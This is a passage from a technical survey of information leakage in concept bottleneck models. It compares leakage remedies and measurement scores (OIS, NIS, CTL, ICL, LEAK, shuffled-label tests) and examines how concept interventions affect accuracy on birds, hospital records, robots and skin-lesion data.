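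Adding a third, unlabelled unit for the missing concept didn't reliably fix this. The two named units still predicted the missing sign with AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.69. Across training runs, the extra unit's AUROC was 0.4 ± 0.4, which the researchers took to mean that it didn't consistently align with the missing concept. But high values of an unlabelled unit needn't mean "positive", so an AUROC near 0 is as informative as one near 1. An average of 0.4 with such a wide spread suggests that the unit did encode the sign in many runs, sometimes with low values for "positive".

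Models that prevent leakage cannot use it to make up for missing concepts. When Espinosa Zarlenga trained bird models on fewer and fewer concepts, the models that limit task leakage, such as independent models, lost more accuracy than the others.

### Related concepts that the model predicts separately

A model can benefit from leakage even when its concept list is complete. In a standard CBM, the encoder gives each concept its own probability and cannot represent how the concepts depend on one another. Havasi and colleagues use the example of "fur" and "scales", which no animal has together. If the encoder cannot tell which of the two is present, it outputs 0.5 for each. Their hard model samples a zero or one for each concept from these probabilities, so a quarter of its draws describe an animal with both fur and scales, and another quarter an animal with neither. A soft label predictor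 receives the probabilities themselves and can learn that two 0.5s mean the animal has one or the other.

Their remedy is an autoregressive encoder, which predicts the concepts one at a time, each based partly on the earlier ones. After sampling "fur", it can make "scales" very unlikely. They tested it on CUB and on hospital records, where the concepts were 22 findings such as "severe fever" and the target was a warning score from 0 to 15. Both concept lists were complete. For concept accuracy, a prediction is correct only if every concept is right.

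| Model | Birds: concepts | Birds: species | Hospital: concepts | Hospital: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% | 38.7% | 45.9% |
| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% | 38.7% | 47.6% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 1) | 47.7% | 75.4% | 38.7% | 48.0% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% | 38.7% | 46.6% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% | 41.0% | 48.5% |

The bird results overstate the advantage of the hard models. The plain hard model got all the concepts right in 68.0% of photographs, and the independent soft model in 48.1%. Leakage can't explain this gap, because both encoders learned from concept labels alone. But the hard model trained for 150 passes through the data and the soft one for 60, and the hard model's label predictor was a small neural network, while the soft one's was linear. On the hospital records, where both trained for 20 passes, their concept accuracy was identical.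 The plain hard model's task accuracy on those records was 1.4 points lower than with joint training, but the hard model with an autoregressive encoder did better than joint training.

The autoregressive model's two bird scores are nearly equal because, with the voted labels, getting all 112 concepts right amounts to identifying the species. After predicting a few concepts, the encoder can infer the rest of that species' list, so its scores reflect both what is in the image and what it infers from earlier concepts. Training it took roughly five to seven times as much computing time as training the soft models.

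A model can represent the dependence between concepts without creating a new route for leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes another such model and tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels, which should reduce performance to chance if a model relies on the concepts' meanings. The new model showed no sign of leakage, while an existing model that uses continuous CLIP scores leaked strongly.

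A label predictor that is too simple can also lead concept units to carry unintended information. Debot and Marra give an example where the answer is "yes" if exactly one of two concepts is present. The concepts determine the answer, but no weighted sum of their 0-or-1 values can separate "yes" from "no". A model with a linear label predictor therefore needs a side channel even though its concept list is complete.

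Soft units could replace the side channel. Suppose each of two units outputs 0.9 when only its own concept is present, 0.6 when both are, 0.4 when only the other is, and 0.1 when neither is. A threshold of 0.5 always classifies both concepts correctly. The two outputs sum to 1.3 when exactly one concept is present and to 1.2 or 0.2 otherwise, so a cutoff of 1.25 on the sum gives the answer. If each concept is present half the time, independently of the other, each unit carries one full bit about the other concept and one about the answer.

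### Side channels

An engineer can also add separate units to carry information that the named concepts miss. Havasi and colleagues added up to 100 unnamed yes-or-no units to their hard bird model and trained it on partial lists of concepts. It then predicted about as accurately as a soft joint model with the same list. They infer that the unnamed units carried the information that the soft model leaked. Users who want an answer based only on the named concepts can have the model average over the unnamed units' likely values, though this makes it somewhat less accurate.

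Researchers disagree about whether to call this leakage. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) say that an unrestricted side channel introduces leakage, and they propose ways to reduce it. Espinosa Zarlenga treats the channel as part of every concept's representation, so that it can leak information about the answer and any other concept. If you apply the definitions of leakage to the named units alone, a side channel can make a model look better, because a channel that carries the whole answer removes any training pressure on the named units to encode it. Those units could then be free of leakage but have no effect on the prediction. Debot and Marra instead penalise the model during training when its answers with and without the side channel differ.

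### Predicting a concept doesn't restrict a unit to it

Almudévar and colleagues trace leakage in concept bottleneck models to the training objective, which does not impose a bottleneck because it has no term limiting the information in each unit. The concept loss trains a unit to make its concept easy to predict, which amounts to raising I(Z;C), where Z is the unit's value and C is the concept. Extra information in Z never lowers that quantity. In the worst case, they point out, a unit could encode the entire image and still satisfy the concept loss.

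This argument is strongest for vector units, which have plenty of room for other information. For a scalar unit that outputs a probability, cross-entropy is lowest at a single value for each image, the true probability that the concept is present. A perfectly trained unit would therefore carry only its uncertainty about the concept. But training never reaches this optimum. When an image leaves no doubt about the concept, the best logit is infinite, so any logit that training reaches falls short by an amount that can vary from image to image.

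Their "minimal" CBM adds a third term to the joint loss:

task loss + β × (sum of the concept losses) + γ × (sum over the units of (z − t)²).

Here z is a unit's value and t is a fixed target, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it's absent. The weights β and γ set the importance of the two concept terms. The new term pulls the unit for black wings towards the same value for every image with black wings, whatever else the image shows. During training, the model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each unit.

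The squared distance comes from their stricter condition, that I(Z;X|C) should be zero. Nobody can compute that quantity directly, but it is at most the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the unit's distribution for one image and a fixed distribution shared by all images with the same concept value. If both are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, that divergence is half the squared distance between their centres.

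In the four-value example, the outputs 0.9 and 0.8 correspond to logits of 2.2 and 1.4. The penalty pulls both logits towards 3. Under noise of that size, the gap of 0.8 between them carries only about 0.1 bits of information about Y, down from 1, even before the penalty makes them equal.

### What the penalty removes

To test this, Almudévar and colleagues left some attributes that help determine the answer out of the concept list. They then estimated how much of the uncertainty about those attributes the units removed once the concepts were known. Each table cell gives this leftover information and then task accuracy, both in percent. MPI3D, like Shapes3D, contains pictures of simple objects with controlled properties. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and AwA2 contains photographs of animals. The last column gives only task accuracy, for an autoregressive model with hard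 units.

| Dataset | Ordinary CBM | Minimal, weak penalty | Minimal, strong penalty | Hard units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1 / 99.9 | 10.7 / 92.7 | 0.0 / 24.9 | 24.2 |
| Shapes3D | 18.1 / 100.0 | 2.5 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 30.1 | 29.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 17.6 / 70.5 | 68.9 |
| CUB | 3.8 / 77.6 | 3.4 / 78.3 | 2.4 / 73.5 | 75.5 |
| AwA2 | 1.4 / 91.1 | 1.0 / 90.6 | 0.7 / 88.7 | 89.9 |

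On the two datasets of simple objects, the strong penalty removed all the leftover information the researchers could detect, and accuracy fell from about 100% to between 25% and 30%. The hard units achieved similar accuracy, which is probably close to the highest these concepts allow. The ordinary model's near-perfect accuracy had depended almost entirely on information outside its named concepts.

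The method was much less effective on CIFAR-10, where the strong penalty lowered accuracy by 3.3 points and left nearly all of the extra information in place. The researchers acknowledge that complete removal is difficult on highly varied images, the kind most users have.

With the weak penalty on Shapes3D, the model named the object's shape with perfect accuracy, compared with 29.7% for hard units. It must still have been getting the shape through its units. The leftover score, only 2.5%, does not reflect this because it covers only the omitted attributes, here the colours of the floor and wall, and a unit can encode the shape without encoding either colour. By the definition of task leakage, this model leaked about as much as the ordinary one.

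The researchers also looked for information irrelevant to the task, such as the viewing angle in Shapes3D. The ordinary model's units removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about it, and those of a concept embedding model, which can hold more information, removed 40.9%. Neither loss encouraged or discouraged keeping this information. With even a weak version of the new penalty, the figure was zero. Concept accuracy fell only slightly, from 96.3% to 95.8% on CUB with the strong penalty.

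### Hard units, independent training and restricted connections

A hard unit can leak only through its mistakes, because a unit that always matches its concept is the same variable as the concept. A "black wings" unit would leak, for instance, if it were wrong mainly about one species. High concept accuracy therefore limits leakage in a hard unit, but not in a soft one. However, the threshold removes leakage only from what the label predictor receives, so a radiologist who looks at the probability instead of the 0 or 1 would still see a leaky score. When Almudévar and colleagues examined the scores behind the hard units on MPI3D, they found as much leftover information as in an ordinary CBM (28.2% and 28.1%).

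How much hard units reduce task accuracy depends on the concept list. With the complete list for the hospital records, plain hard units lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and autoregressive ones did not lower it. In the table above, where the lists were incomplete, autoregressive hard units lowered accuracy by between 1 and 5 points on photographs and by 70 or more on the simple objects.

Independent training keeps the label predictor from learning to decode the encoder's small variations. In experiments by Havasi and colleagues, it lowered task accuracy by 2.6 points on birds and 2.1 on hospital records compared with joint training at λ = 1. Part of that drop is unrelated to leakage, because a label predictor trained on the encoder's real outputs can also learn which units are unreliable. The encoder is the same as in sequential training, so its units carry the same extra information. If an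 engineer later trains a new label predictor on the encoder's outputs, the leakage returns.

Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, have the designer draw a graph of which concepts may influence which answers. The network has no other connections apart from an optional side channel. In their clothing example, "T-shirt", "pullover" and "shirt" all depend on the single concept "tops". They report that this can avoid leakage without hard units, judging leakage by whether the model's accuracy exceeds the best achievable with the true concepts. The graph stops the label predictor from comparing unrelated units, such as "fur" and "tail", but doesn't limit what information a permitted unit carries. A soft "tops" unit could still output 0.97 for a T-shirt, 0.93 for a pullover and 0.89 for a shirt, and a linear label predictor could tell the three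 apart.

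## Methods for measuring leakage

A leakage score compares the information in a concept unit with the information in the concept's true value. Researchers have proposed at least half a dozen such scores, and two of them can rank the same models in opposite orders.

### Predicting one concept from another's unit

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, introduced two impurity scores. For the oracle impurity score (OIS), the evaluator trains a small neural network for every pair of concepts, to predict the true value of concept j from unit i. The AUROCs go into a table with a row for each unit and a column for each concept. A second table holds the AUROCs that the true value of concept i achieves in place of the unit. With k concepts, the score is

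OIS = (2/k) × √(sum of the squared differences between the two tables).

AUROCs normally lie between 0.5 and 1, so two of them differ by at most 0.5 and the score runs from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means that every unit predicts every concept exactly as well as the true label does. For CUB's 112 concepts, the first table alone requires 12,432 networks (112 × 111).

The OIS detects information about the answer only if that information also helps to predict another concept. The score squares each difference, which discards its direction, so a unit that reveals too little about other concepts raises the score just as a leaky one does. An inaccurate unit also raises the score, even if it leaks nothing, because on the tables' diagonals the score compares the unit's AUROC for its own concept with a perfect 1.

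The niche impurity score (NIS) measures information about a concept that is spread over several units. For each concept, the evaluator ranks the units by how closely they relate to it, sets the top ones aside, and measures how well the rest together predict the concept. The score is the average of the resulting AUROCs over all concepts and cut-offs, and 0.5 means that the remaining units predict no better than chance. The NIS does not correct for real correlations between concepts, so even perfect units can score above 0.5 if, for example, black wings and black tails tend to occur together.

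*CBM-Bench* (2026) measures purity by finding the unit that best matches each true concept and comparing it with the second-best match. A wide gap between the two counts as high purity. But the best match does not have to be the unit named after the concept, so a digit model that had swapped "zero" and "one" could still get a top score.

### Bits about the answer

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, based two scores on mutual information. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for one concept is

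CTL = max(0, (I(Ĉ;Y) − I(C;Y)) / H(Y)),

where Ĉ is the unit's value, C the true concept and Y the answer. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, before you know anything else. A model's CTL is the average over its concepts, and the "max" stops a uselessly vague unit from cancelling out a leak elsewhere.

Suppose 80 photographs show two species, 40 of each, and a "black wings" unit gives only four different outputs:

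| Black wings | Unit's output | Species A | Species B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.9 | 27 | 3 |
| Yes | 0.7 | 3 | 7 |
| No | 0.3 | 7 | 3 |
| No | 0.1 | 3 | 27 |

The species are equally common, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Of the 40 black-winged birds, 30 are species A, and 30 of the other 40 are species B. Knowing the true concept therefore leaves you 75% sure of the species, which is 0.81 bits of uncertainty, so I(C;Y) is 0.19. For the 60 birds with outputs of 0.9 or 0.1, you are 90% sure of the species (0.47 bits). For the 20 birds with the other two outputs, you are 70% sure (0.88 bits). The average over all 80 birds is 0.57 bits, so I(Ĉ;Y) is 0.43 and the CTL is 0.43 − 0.19, or 0.24. Thresholding the outputs at 0.5 would make the unit identical to the concept and reduce the CTL to zero.

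Dividing by H(Y) makes scores on different tasks hard to compare. With 200 equally common species, H(Y) is 7.6 bits, so a unit that leaks one bit about the species scores only 0.13.

The interconcept leakage score (ICL) covers pairs of units:

ICL = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ;Ĉⱼ)/√(H(Ĉᵢ)H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ)/√(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ))).

The ICL for a pair of units is zero when the units share no more information, relative to their entropies, than the two true concepts do. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead divides both the units' shared information and the true concepts' shared information by the entropies of the units, so its values aren't directly comparable. For CUB, the CTL requires 112 estimates and the ICL 6,216, plus the same number for the true labels, but none requires training a network.

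A unit can measure the wrong feature entirely and still have a CTL of zero. Suppose black tails are exactly as informative about the species as black wings, the two vary independently within each species, and the "black wings" unit responds to the tail instead. The unit then carries 0.19 bits about the species, the same as the wings would, so its CTL is zero. The ICL will reveal the problem only if the model also has a tail unit, because the two units will then be identical.

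### All the units at once

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate how much the units add to the true concepts:

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C),

where Ĉ and C now stand for all the units and all the concepts together. The evaluator trains one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the units. After adjusting both so that their confidence matches their accuracy, the evaluator averages −log p over new examples, where p is the probability a classifier gives to the correct answer. The difference between the two averages is the estimate, so the method needs just two classifiers. It doesn't show which unit is leaking.

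If "black wings" is the only concept, this measure gives 0.24 bits for the four-output unit, the same as before. For the unit that reports the tail, it gives 0.14 bits. The reason for the difference is that, for any single unit,

I(Ĉ;Y) − I(C;Y) = I(Y;Ĉ|C) − I(Y;C|Ĉ).

The CTL takes the information that the unit adds and subtracts the information that it lacks, while Makonnen and colleagues count only the first.

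Their measure also detects information carried only by a combination of units. Suppose the "fur" and "tail" units each output 0.8 or 0.9 equally often, and the two outputs always match for cats and differ for dogs. If cats and dogs are equally common, neither unit alone carries any information about the animal or the other unit, so the CTL and ICL are both zero. However, a classifier that takes both outputs can identify every animal correctly.

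The measure counts only information about the target that the full set of concepts lacks. CUB's voted concept labels determine the species, so H(Y|C) is zero and the measured leakage must also be zero, whatever extra information the units carry.

Surplus accuracy has the same limitation. Kalampalikis and colleagues define it as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best achievable from the true concepts. On clothing pictures with eight concepts, too few to tell a shirt from a T-shirt, the true concepts allow 60% accuracy. A standard CBM reached 91.2%, a surplus of 31 points. This test takes about the least computation of any, since it only requires training one classifier on the true labels, and a large surplus is hard to explain without leakage. However, the classifier has to be good enough to find the best achievable accuracy. Kalampalikis and colleagues used linear classifiers,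 which would underestimate it on a task that isn't linear in the concepts. A surplus of zero is weak evidence that there is no leakage, because a model with inaccurate concepts could gain ten points from leakage and still not exceed the best achievable accuracy. On CUB that accuracy is 100%, so no model can have a surplus.

The LEAK score of Debole and colleagues partly avoids this problem by deliberately using incomplete lists. The evaluator orders the concepts from least to most correlated with the answer, then trains two linear classifiers on the first concept, one using its true labels and the other its unit. The evaluator repeats this with the first two concepts, then the first three, and so on, which takes 224 classifiers for 112 concepts. LEAK is the average amount by which the units' F1 exceeds the labels' F1, counting negative gaps as zero and dividing by the largest possible value.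 A few nearly irrelevant labels should predict the answer badly, so if the corresponding units predict it well, they must contain other information. A score of zero means that the units never beat the labels. Debole and colleagues acknowledge that a linear classifier can miss information in a non-linear form, such as the matching outputs for cats.

### Retraining on shuffled labels

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* tests a training method instead of a finished model. The experimenter shuffles the concept labels across the training images, so that a picture of a whale might get all the labels of a tractor, and retrains the model with the same settings. Each set of labels stays intact, so the concepts remain as common and as correlated with each other as before, but the labels carry no information about the image or the answer. If the model's predictions depend on what the concepts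 mean, its task accuracy should fall to chance.

The paper reports this test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with 892 concepts labelled by CLIP. The latent class model and an ordinary hard CBM both scored 1.0%, which is chance level. A stochastic CBM, which models correlations between concepts with a normal distribution over their logits, scored 5.0%. A label-free CBM, whose units learn to match CLIP's similarity scores, reached 65.3%. In another of the paper's experiments, it reached 64.8% with unshuffled labels.

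The label-free result is probably another case of random units preserving nearly everything in an image network's output. The model has more units than the 512 numbers in a typical CLIP output, and it rescales the units before passing them to the label predictor, which magnifies small differences. The experimenter also had to switch off the method's quality filter, which would otherwise have removed every concept in the test. The test shows that this model's task accuracy is no evidence that its concepts mean anything, but the units trained on real labels could still be meaningful.

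Passing the test is weaker evidence than it looks for models with hard units. When the labels are random, the concept loss pushes each probability towards the concept's overall frequency, and small variations around that frequency barely affect the zeros and ones that the model draws. With real labels, the probabilities vary much more and the unit's mistakes can carry information. The test also requires a full training run and the model's training data.

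### Agreement between scores

Debole and colleagues computed LEAK and an OIS for the models they had trained on labels from different sources. Lower scores are better on both measures. Their version of the OIS is based on how much a random forest relies on each unit, rather than on AUROCs.

| Source of concept labels | Birds: LEAK | Birds: OIS | Shapes3D: LEAK | Shapes3D: OIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
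| People | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| LLaVA | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| CLIP scores, used directly | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| CLIP scores, used for training | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

On birds, the model trained on human labels has the worst LEAK and the best OIS. On Shapes3D, the Grounding DINO model has the best LEAK and ties for the worst OIS. The scores could both be right, since LEAK measures information about the answer and the OIS measures information about other concepts. Alternatively, both may also respond to concept accuracy, in opposite directions, which Campbell and Fiske would call a failure of discriminant validity. Debole and colleagues found that the OIS was lower for models with more accurate concepts. LEAK can be low simply because the units carry little information about the answer, and the Grounding DINO model's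 task predictions on Shapes3D were close to random.

Raman and colleagues found some support for the OIS in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, where it agreed with a separate measure of robustness on most of their datasets. But in their study of locality, neither impurity score could distinguish networks whose concept scores changed a lot after an edit to an irrelevant part of the image from networks whose scores didn't. The impurity scores use only ordinary test images, whose concepts the networks predicted correctly.

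This limitation applies to every score computed from unedited data. If black wings and black tails always occurred together in the test photographs, a "black wings" unit that detected only tails would get the same scores as one that detected only wings. Even after measuring leakage, researchers therefore still need to edit the tail in the photographs and check whether the unit responds.

### Leakage planted on purpose

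Makonnen and colleagues tested their measure on artificial data where they could control the leakage. Each example had 500 or 2,500 random features. The first b features determined the true concepts, and the rest leaked into the predicted concepts, which they computed by formula instead of training a model. The answer, one of five classes, depended on both the concepts and the leaked features. Raising b left fewer features to leak, so their measure should fall as b rises. They tried 30 values of b with 500, 2,000 or 10,000 examples, 50 or 200 concepts, two levels of noise and three kinds of classifier.

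The estimates fell in nearly all settings, but the results depended heavily on the classifier. XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, gave the steadiest results. A neural network with one hidden layer did reasonably well when there was little noise. Random forests often gave estimates that barely changed with the amount of leakage, and many of these were negative, which is impossible for a true amount of information. The experiment tested whether the estimates moved in the right direction but didn't compare them with the true leakage in bits, so an estimate of 0.3 bits may not mean that 0.3 bits leaked.

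In a preliminary test with trained soft CBMs, the estimates also fell as λ rose, as they should.

Parisini and colleagues created conditions that ought to cause leakage and checked whether their two scores, CTL and ICL, rose. They counted a comparison as detecting more leakage only if at least one score was clearly higher and the other wasn't clearly lower. When they removed concepts from five datasets, they detected more leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. In the bird models, they kept 22 of the 112 concepts. When they gave a linear label predictor a task that wasn't linear in the concepts, they detected more leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons.

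Parisini and colleagues also tested the measures on hard, independently trained models, for which the correct score was zero. The CTL and ICL were close to zero for all of them. The OIS was well above zero, about as high as for models with substantial leakage, and the NIS was high on every dataset. They say that hard models have no leakage by construction. This is slightly too strong, because a hard unit can leak information through its mistakes, but such leakage wouldn't explain scores as high as those of leaky soft models.

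Lower OIS and NIS scores don't necessarily mean less leakage, which weakens some published claims. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that its training penalties give the lowest OIS and NIS among the methods compared, even after removing many concepts. Some of that improvement could come from more accurate concepts, and in the experiments of Parisini and colleagues, the leakier model tended to have the lower NIS.

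### Predicting failures under intervention

To validate the CTL and ICL without relying on another leakage score, Parisini and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lose when their concepts are corrected. They set all of a model's concepts to their true values and subtracted its resulting accuracy from that of a label predictor trained on the true concepts. A model whose label predictor relies on leaked information should do badly once the corrections remove that information.

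One test compared three pairs of models that had nearly identical concept and task accuracy but lost different amounts of accuracy under intervention. The most extreme pair was two soft models with perfect concept and task accuracy on Shapes3D. Under intervention, the one trained with λ = 0.1 lost nothing, and the one trained with λ = 0.01 lost 67 percentage points. The leakier models in the other pairs lost 30 and 14 points. The CTL and ICL identified the leakier model in all three pairs. The OIS couldn't separate the models because each measurement trains new networks, which made repeated measurements of the same model vary too much.

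The researchers then trained many soft and logit models with different values of λ on eight datasets and correlated each score with the accuracy lost. TabularToy contains numbers generated by formula, dSprites simple drawn shapes, and HAM10K photographs of skin lesions. "Related" means the researchers made the concepts more strongly correlated.

| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
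| TabularToy, related | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, related | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Shapes3D | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Shapes3D, related | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| HAM10K | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

The CTL's correlation was statistically significant on all eight datasets, the ICL's on five and the OIS's on three. The CTL outperformed the OIS on every dataset, but the OIS did slightly better than the ICL on three, although Parisini and colleagues write that both of their scores outperform the OIS on all eight. All three scores did worse when the concepts were related, as they usually are in real data. On the skin lesions, the CTL explains only about a quarter of the variance in the accuracy lost (0.49 squared).

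These correlations probably overstate how well the scores would help someone choose between two similar models. λ ranged from 0.01 to 10 on some datasets and from 0.001 on others. Lowering λ increases both leakage and the damage from interventions, so any score that tracked λ would have correlated with the accuracy lost. The TabularToy pair is better evidence here because both models had λ = 5 and differed only in whether their units held probabilities or logits.

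The accuracy lost under intervention is also an imperfect standard. Parisini and colleagues regard a large loss as proof of leakage but a small loss as inconclusive. Even a large loss is doubtful proof for logit units, because someone has to choose which logits stand for "present" and "absent", and a bad choice could lower accuracy without any leakage. A leakage score that disagrees with the intervention results could therefore be the better measure.

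### Vector units, and measuring the wrong variable

Measuring leakage is harder when each concept unit is a vector. Parisini and colleagues estimate mutual information from nearest neighbours. For each example, the method finds the distance to its third-nearest neighbour using both variables together, then counts how many examples lie within that distance on each variable alone. The estimate is high when these counts are small, which happens when the variables are closely related. Unrelated variables produce large counts and a low estimate, because many examples that are close on one variable are far apart on the other.

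The method depends on each point having close neighbours. The concept embedding models used vectors of 16 numbers. Dividing the range of each number into ten parts gives 10¹⁶ cells, and CUB has 11,788 photographs, so almost every photograph would be alone in its cell. This sparsity biases the estimate by an amount that depends on the number of dimensions. The CTL subtracts an estimate for a true concept, which is a single number, from an estimate for the unit. If the unit is a vector, the two biases wouldn't cancel, and a difference of 0.1 could come entirely from the estimator.

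Parisini and colleagues therefore dropped the subtraction and compared I(unit;Y)/H(Y) between models whose vectors had the same length. Task accuracy rose with this quantity and had no clear relation to concept accuracy. They also measured how much information each vector contained about the true values of the other concepts. This information increased with λ, whereas in scalar models a higher λ had generally reduced leakage. Because the measure has no baseline, some of the increase may be legitimate, since a vector that represents its own concept better will also predict related concepts better. That can't explain the increase on datasets with unrelated concepts.

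When they applied the CTL and ICL instead to p, the probability shown to a person, both scores fell as λ rose. An evaluator who measured only p would have concluded that stronger concept training was removing the leakage, even though the vectors the label predictor receives were carrying more information about other concepts.

Parisini and colleagues found another form of leakage specific to these models, which they call alignment leakage. Training sometimes replaces p with the true value of the concept, so the label predictor often receives whichever of c⁺ and c⁻ is correct for the image. The network can learn to put more information about the answer into that vector. They measure this leakage by comparing the information about the answer in the correct and incorrect vectors, and found it on TabularToy and CUB but not on the other three datasets they tested. Alignment leakage could make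 a model do well under intervention, so the accuracy lost under intervention is no longer a useful check.

A leakage score can also be low because the model doesn't use the units being measured. *Measuring What Matters: Synthetic Benchmarks for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.052 for a standard CBM and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, based on one training run each. An energy-based CBM scored 0.002, with an ICL of zero. The paper attributes this to the model predicting the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. The same could happen in any model with a strong side channel.

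### How hard the evaluator looked

In principle, even the amount of leakage in a single soft unit depends on how precisely you read its value. With enough decimal places, the unit will usually give every photograph in a test set a different value. Anyone with a table matching those values to species could look up the answer, so the exact values contain all the information about the species. The leakage that matters is the information a classifier can learn to extract and use on new photographs, which depends on the classifier and how many examples it has.

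Two classifiers can therefore give different results for the same unit. For the earlier unit that outputs 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 or 0.1, a linear classifier identifies at most 75% of the species correctly, while a small decision tree identifies all of them. In the cat and dog example, the linear classifier detects no leakage.

For the two-classifier method of Makonnen and colleagues, the effect is easy to write down. A classifier's average −log p exceeds the true uncertainty by some amount, because no trained classifier is perfect. Call this excess e₁ for the classifier that has only the true concepts and e₂ for the one that also has the units. On average over new data,

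estimate = true leakage + e₁ − e₂.

The second classifier's task is harder because it takes twice as many inputs and has to find small patterns in continuous values. If it performs poorly, e₂ is large and the estimate is too low. The estimate becomes negative if e₂ exceeds e₁ by more than the true leakage, which explains the impossible results from random forests. A weak first classifier raises the estimate and can make leakage appear where there is none.

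An evaluator who reports no leakage should at least state which estimator they used, which units they examined and how much data they had. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) trains a collection of similarly accurate models to disagree about concepts, and reports that the extra disagreement did not raise the CTL or ICL on photographs of animals. It uses nearest-neighbour estimates on held-out data, which is reasonable for scalar units, but both scores could miss leaked information encoded across several units.

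The evaluator's classifier should be at least as powerful as the model's own label predictor. If the label predictor has hidden layers and the evaluator uses a linear classifier, the model may be using information that the evaluator can't detect. The evaluator can also plant a leak in the model under test, for instance by adding 0.01 to the "black wings" score for half of the species, and run the same measurement again. If the measured leakage doesn't rise, a result of zero for the original model shows only that any leak was too small for this method to find or was encoded in a way it can't detect.

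## What happens when a person corrects a concept, and whether leakage can be harmless

Researchers test concept models by correcting their concepts. If a radiologist corrects a unit that has missed a bone spur, the model's grade for the knee should move towards the right one. If the unit stands for bone spurs and the label predictor uses it as a radiologist would, such corrections should improve the grades on average. If they make the grades worse, at least one of those assumptions is probably false. An improvement is harder to interpret, because the correction replaces the value the encoder computed.

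### The first correction curves

Koh and colleagues simulated the radiologist by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded readings, one at a time and in a fixed order. They measured the root-mean-square error in the knee grade, which runs from 0 to 3. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model had the lowest error, although before any corrections its error was slightly higher than that of the sequential and joint models (0.435 against 0.418). Its label predictor had been trained on true concept values, which are what corrections supply.

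Corrections didn't always help. In a joint knee model with λ at 0.01 instead of 1, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. Corrections also helped less when the label predictor was a single linear layer instead of a three-layer network. For the independent and sequential models, this change didn't affect the concept scores, so the difference came from the label predictor alone. Koh and colleagues could not explain why corrections helped the linear predictor less.

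In the bird task, corrections helped the independent and sequential models, but a large gain required correcting several groups of concepts. Corrections did not help the joint model. The researchers suspected that part of the problem was their percentile method of setting logits. When they retrained the joint model to pass on probabilities instead of logits, corrections worked better, but the species error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

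Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the bird curves are optimistic, because their simulated expert never makes a mistake and assumes that all birds of a species look alike. They corrected only concepts visible in the photograph but took the values from the vote within each species, so "correcting" a brown female's wings could mean changing them to black. That would be false of the bird in the photograph but would still make the right species more likely. With these labels, part of the gain may come from telling the model about the species.

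### When the true value makes the answer worse

It's easier to find out why corrections fail when the researcher knows the rule that connects concepts to answers. In *Measuring What Matters: Synthetic Benchmarks for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) drew two types of fictional robots that differ in physical features such as foot shape. A standard CBM trained on the concepts in the rule correctly identified 84.5% of the robots before corrections and 92.0% after. An ordinary network without concepts reached 88%.

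The result reversed when CLIP supplied the concept labels. The model identified 71.9% of the robots by itself, but only 53.6% after the researchers entered the true concept values, which is little better than chance.

To find out why, they repeated the corrections using the model's own concept predictions. If a unit's score meant "present", they entered "present", so no prediction changed. On the robots they intervened on, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, compared with 14.7 points when they entered the true values. With a list of concepts written by a language model, it fell by 7.8 points in both cases. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that the label predictor had relied on leaked information in the exact scores, which any intervention destroys. The extreme scores they entered, again the 5th and 95th percentiles, could also have caused errors in the label predictor. In either case, the model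 depended on something other than whether the concept was present.

They found similar results on two datasets of real photographs. One showed skin lesions, with seven concepts labelled by clinicians. The other covered 25 species from CUB, with the workers' original labels.

| Source of concept labels | Lesions: before | Lesions: all corrected | Birds: before | Birds: all corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
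| People | 69.0% | 83.8% | 39.6% | 70.6% |
| CLIP | 69.7% | 68.8% | 84.8% | 44.5% |

The bird figures come from one training run per model, but the differences are very large. Someone choosing a bird model by its accuracy before correction would pick the CLIP version, which is 45 points more accurate. After an expert corrects it, the CLIP version is 26 points less accurate than the other model. On the lesions, the CLIP version's accuracy drops to 60.0% after two corrections, although its final accuracy is nearly unchanged.

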